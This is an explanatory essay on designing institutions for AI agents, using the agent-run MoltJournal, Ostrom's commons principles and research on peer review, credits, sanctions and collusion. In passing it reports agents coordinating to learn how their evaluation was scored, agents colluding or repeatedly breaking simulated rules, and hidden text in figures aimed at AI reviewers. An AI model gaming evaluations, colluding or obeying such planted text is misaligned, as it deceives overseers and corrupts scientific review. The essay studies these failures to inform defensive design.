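Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, other researchers review it for mistakes. Reviewing takes time and does little for the reviewer's career, but every author depends on it. Papers used to take so long to write that no one could ask for many reviews. AI agents can write papers much faster, and the people or organisations that run them may feel no obligation to review anything in return.

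Törnberg uses this problem to show how someone might design an institution for agents. The working example is MoltJournal, where agents write, review and revise the papers.

Like the fish in the Fishbanks game, reviewers' time runs out if everyone takes too much. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) identified eight conditions that the successful ones tended to meet:

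1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors watch how people use the resource, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
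8. Large systems consist of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

Törnberg draws mainly on the conditions about membership, monitoring, sanctions and disputes. These conditions worked among farmers who expected to meet again and couldn't easily change their names, which isn't true of agents.

### When cooperation makes a group less reliable

Unlike farmers who share a pasture, who mainly need to cooperate, reviewers also need to judge papers correctly. Social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, addresses this need. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a group's conclusions are reliable only if it has public standards and responds to criticism. In Kevin Zollman's mathematical models, more communication can make a group agree too early.

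Suppose ten laboratories are comparing an old treatment with a new one that is better, but the first trial of the new treatment goes poorly by chance. If all ten laboratories hear about the result at once, they may all drop the new treatment, and nobody will collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake. If only three hear about it, the other seven will keep testing the new treatment.

Peer review can miss more errors when reviewers defer to each other. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of noticing a serious error. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the second and third read the first review and simply agree with it, the chance is 30%. This kind of cooperation saves time, but it makes the error about eleven times as likely to get through.

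Newsroom America reported in December 2026 that nine AI systems unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected, after reading assessments written by other AI systems. The conference may have been wrong, but reading the same assessments may have influenced all nine systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the paper's quality than nine independent reviews would be.

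A group can also cooperate and judge well while pursuing the wrong aim, as OpenAI's 1,200 agents did in July 2026 when they worked together to find out how their evaluation was scored.

### Seven principles and five rules

Törnberg turns this research into seven principles for designing agents' institutions. MoltJournal implements the first five:

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Rule in MoltJournal |
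|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Operators use reviews without supplying any | Reviewing earns the credits needed to publish |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors may be biased or favour certain operators | No editor-in-chief, and a public record of decisions |
| Functional differentiation | One decision mixes two different questions | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important |
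| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Reviewers share the same errors | Panels mix model families where possible |
| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Mistakes survive publication | Papers remain open to correction |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | Agents pursue aims that nobody legitimately chose | None |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | Rules have unexpected effects | None |

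Agents use the journal through software and don't need a web page. The rules are in a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions, and the journal records which model produced each contribution. Software enforces the rules, and anyone can download the log of submissions, reviews and decisions, as Torres (2026) explains in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science.

Human journals have limited space, so they often reject careful studies that merely repeat an earlier result or find no effect. Under the third rule, a journal for agents can publish every sound paper and use importance only to decide what readers see first. Readers then learn which ideas failed, and fewer agents waste time trying them again.

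Editors are a harder problem. Törnberg suggests choosing agents with a record of good reviews and decisions, and letting authors appeal to someone independent. But if an editor's score depends on how often others agree with it, the editor has a reason to avoid unpopular decisions, even correct ones. An agent hearing an appeal may also repeat the editor's mistake if both run the same model.

The missing sixth principle is about the purpose of the research. Törnberg proposes that people set goals and reward validated progress, while agents choose the methods. For example, a public funder might offer a reward for a cheaper battery without specifying which materials to try. MoltJournal can check whether a battery paper is sound, but its five rules don't cover whether people want a better battery.

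Törnberg presents the journal as an illustration and reports no submissions, reviews or results. Törnberg designed and runs the journal, and declares this as a competing interest. Attracting participants may be difficult. The founder of another platform wrote in the LessWrong post *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers* that few people were taking part, perhaps because joining took too much effort.

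### Paying for papers with reviews

Törnberg calls the first rule "evaluate-to-publish". An operator earns credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spends them to submit papers. The number of credits required depends on how much evaluation a paper needs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adequate review earns one credit and that submitting a paper requires three credits, because each paper needs three reviews. An operator that has reviewed three papers and wants to submit two can submit one now, but must write three more reviews before submitting the other. Without the rule, it could submit both and leave those three reviews to someone else.

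If everyone starts with no credits, nobody can submit the first paper and there is nothing to review. The journal therefore has to give newcomers some credits or let them submit without credits at first. Either arrangement gives established operators a reason to register again under new names.

Shallow reviews are a more serious weakness. Suppose a careful review, which includes rerunning the paper's analysis, costs $5 in computing, and a few plausible paragraphs cost 5 cents. Even if editors reject 90% of the shallow reviews, an operator needs ten attempts on average to earn a credit, which costs 50 cents. Editors would have to reject 99% before earning a credit with shallow reviews cost as much as earning one with a careful review.

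If operators also lose a credit for each rejected review, shallow reviewing earns nothing on average once editors catch half of it. But editors make mistakes, and if they reject one careful review in ten, the penalty lowers an honest reviewer's average earnings from 0.9 credits per review to 0.8. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which would make editors more accurate but create more work. Checking a random sample would keep that work manageable.

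Operators could defeat the rule by agreeing to approve one another's papers. The credit accounts would not reveal this, because each operator would still earn and spend the correct number of credits. Choosing reviewers at random would help. Suppose 100 operators use the journal, five of them are in a ring, and each paper gets three reviewers from among the other operators. A ring member's paper has a 12% chance of getting at least one reviewer from the ring, but only a 0.4% chance of getting two or more. But if the ring secretly registers 100 extra operators, the chance of getting two or more rises to 53%.

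*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes leniency for whistleblowers among the human remedies that could carry over to AI. The journal could let the first operator who reports a collusion ring keep their credits. Separate operators in a ring would then worry that another might report first, but the rule would do nothing if one person owned the whole ring.

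### Punishing an agent that can be replaced

An agent's reputation is as unreliable at MoltJournal as it was for the furniture maker's retrained agent. If the journal banned an agent, its operator could start an identical copy a minute later. Farmers who overgraze a pasture, by contrast, lose the goodwill of neighbours they have to go on living with.

It is also unclear whether punishment changes what an agent does. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents*, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and the agent reasoned that being reported counted as more conflict.

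*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which people cooperate more once they can punish one another. Language-model agents did not cooperate more, at any of the model sizes tested. One of the models had 32 billion parameters, and today's best models might respond differently.

Anchor is an extreme case, because its instructions made trouble likely. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fined agents told to maximise profit, collusion fell sharply. A sanction may therefore work when it takes away something the agent has been told to pursue, so losing publishing credits might deter an agent whose task is to publish.

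Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues examine sanctions in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They want researchers to evaluate a model together with the group and rules it works under (the "model-in-institution"), because agents that behave well individually can still exhaust a shared resource. This is sensible because models reacted so differently to the same rules in the simulated historical governments.

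They warn that punishment can set off further punishment and that groups may fail to repair the damage afterwards. They don't aim to punish agents more, and they argue that a sanction also needs rules that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

Suppose an agent sends MoltJournal 20 nearly identical reviews in an hour. To make a penalty intelligible, the journal would tell the operator which reviews broke which rule. For the penalty to be legitimate, the rule should already have existed and the editor should have had the authority to apply it. Cancelling the 20 credits would be proportionate for a first offence, while a permanent ban would not. If the operator then showed that a software fault had sent one review 20 times, the journal should be able to restore the agent's standing.

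*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, treats such faults separately. It would quarantine a broken agent before punishing it, but only for a limited time, because checking a permanently broken agent wastes reviewers' time. Its penalties otherwise follow Ostrom's fifth condition, starting with a warning and ending with a ban. Penalties can be useful even when the agent remembers nothing. For example, limiting an agent to one review a day reduces the damage it can do and alerts its operator that something is wrong.

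Törnberg addresses the problem of copies by holding identifiable people or organisations accountable. In MoltJournal, credits and penalties would stay with the operator whenever the agent changes. It makes sense to penalise the operator, who can rewrite a prompt, switch models or stop an agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* reaches a similar conclusion, partly because an operator was responsible for the cheating in one of its experiments.

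This answer has the same weakness as the auction with equal budgets, where Chloe could register as ten people. A university or company is easy enough to identify, but an anonymous operator can abandon its name as easily as an agent can. The journal could demand proof of identity, but that would discourage some honest researchers from joining.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Honest, careful operators can still make the same mistake. If three of them run the same model, their agents may all overlook the same error, and penalizing the operators won't make the reviews independent.

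Individual AI reviewers are now very good. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a panel of excellent reviewers that share blind spots can do worse than a varied panel of weaker ones. Suppose a model notices 90% of serious errors. Three copies with exactly the same blind spots will together miss 10%, while three independent reviewers that each notice only 70% will together miss 2.7%.

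Real models fall between these extremes, because even competing developers train on much of the same text. MoltJournal's mixed panels should therefore help, though probably by less than this calculation suggests. Torres describes a team in a protein design competition that gave one agent the separate role of reviewer. This helped, but errors could still get through because the agents shared assumptions.

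Shared weaknesses also make a panel easier to deceive. Torres describes published figures with hidden text meant to get a good assessment from AI reviewers. A trick that works on one model may work on every reviewer that runs that model.

Rerunning an analysis is a better safeguard than asking for another opinion. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked papers reliably when they ran the code. About two-thirds used Claude models, but a program that fails to reproduce a result will fail for every reviewer, whatever model the reviewer uses. Rerunning the code doesn't catch a badly chosen question or a misleading interpretation. According to Torres, raters considered the agents' papers more rigorous than recent human ones, but less novel and significant.

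The same study provides some evidence against designing everything in advance. The agents founded their own journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their claims before publication, 32 times in all, although nobody required it. A correction rule may therefore add little for models that already do this, at least when they can check a claim by running code and gain nothing by hiding an error.

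### Comparing rules on matched populations

Törnberg accepts that principles from human institutions may not work for agents, and proposes testing them on matched populations that differ only in their rules. For example, researchers could compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing, or reviews written alone with reviews written after a discussion.

It would be best to vary both at once, which takes four groups:

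| | Reviewers work alone | Reviewers discuss first |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reviewing | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Compulsory reviewing | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Compulsory reviewing might improve results when reviewers work alone but harm them when reviewers can talk, because copying someone else's opinion is then the easiest way to earn a credit. To detect this, researchers would need to vary both rules in the same experiment. They would also need to run each group several times, since one influential early paper could mislead a whole group.

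Researchers could measure how well the groups work by giving them papers with known errors and counting how many errors they catch. They could also set problems with verifiable answers, or ask outside laboratories to repeat the findings. Törnberg wants a separate measure of whether agents stay within their authorised goals and avoid forbidden coordination. A group that secretly shared the answers could catch every error but would score badly on this measure.

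Some of the tests should include operators that try to cheat, because tests with only honest agents would not show whether operators can game the credit rule with shallow reviews. The best rules may also change as new models replace old ones, so a journal would have to repeat the comparison from time to time.

Törnberg proposes, among other comparisons, testing the same research agents under rules taken from human science and under rules designed for agents. This would show whether the new rules work better than the ones scientists already have. Most experiments on agents' institutions compare a new rule only with having no rule.
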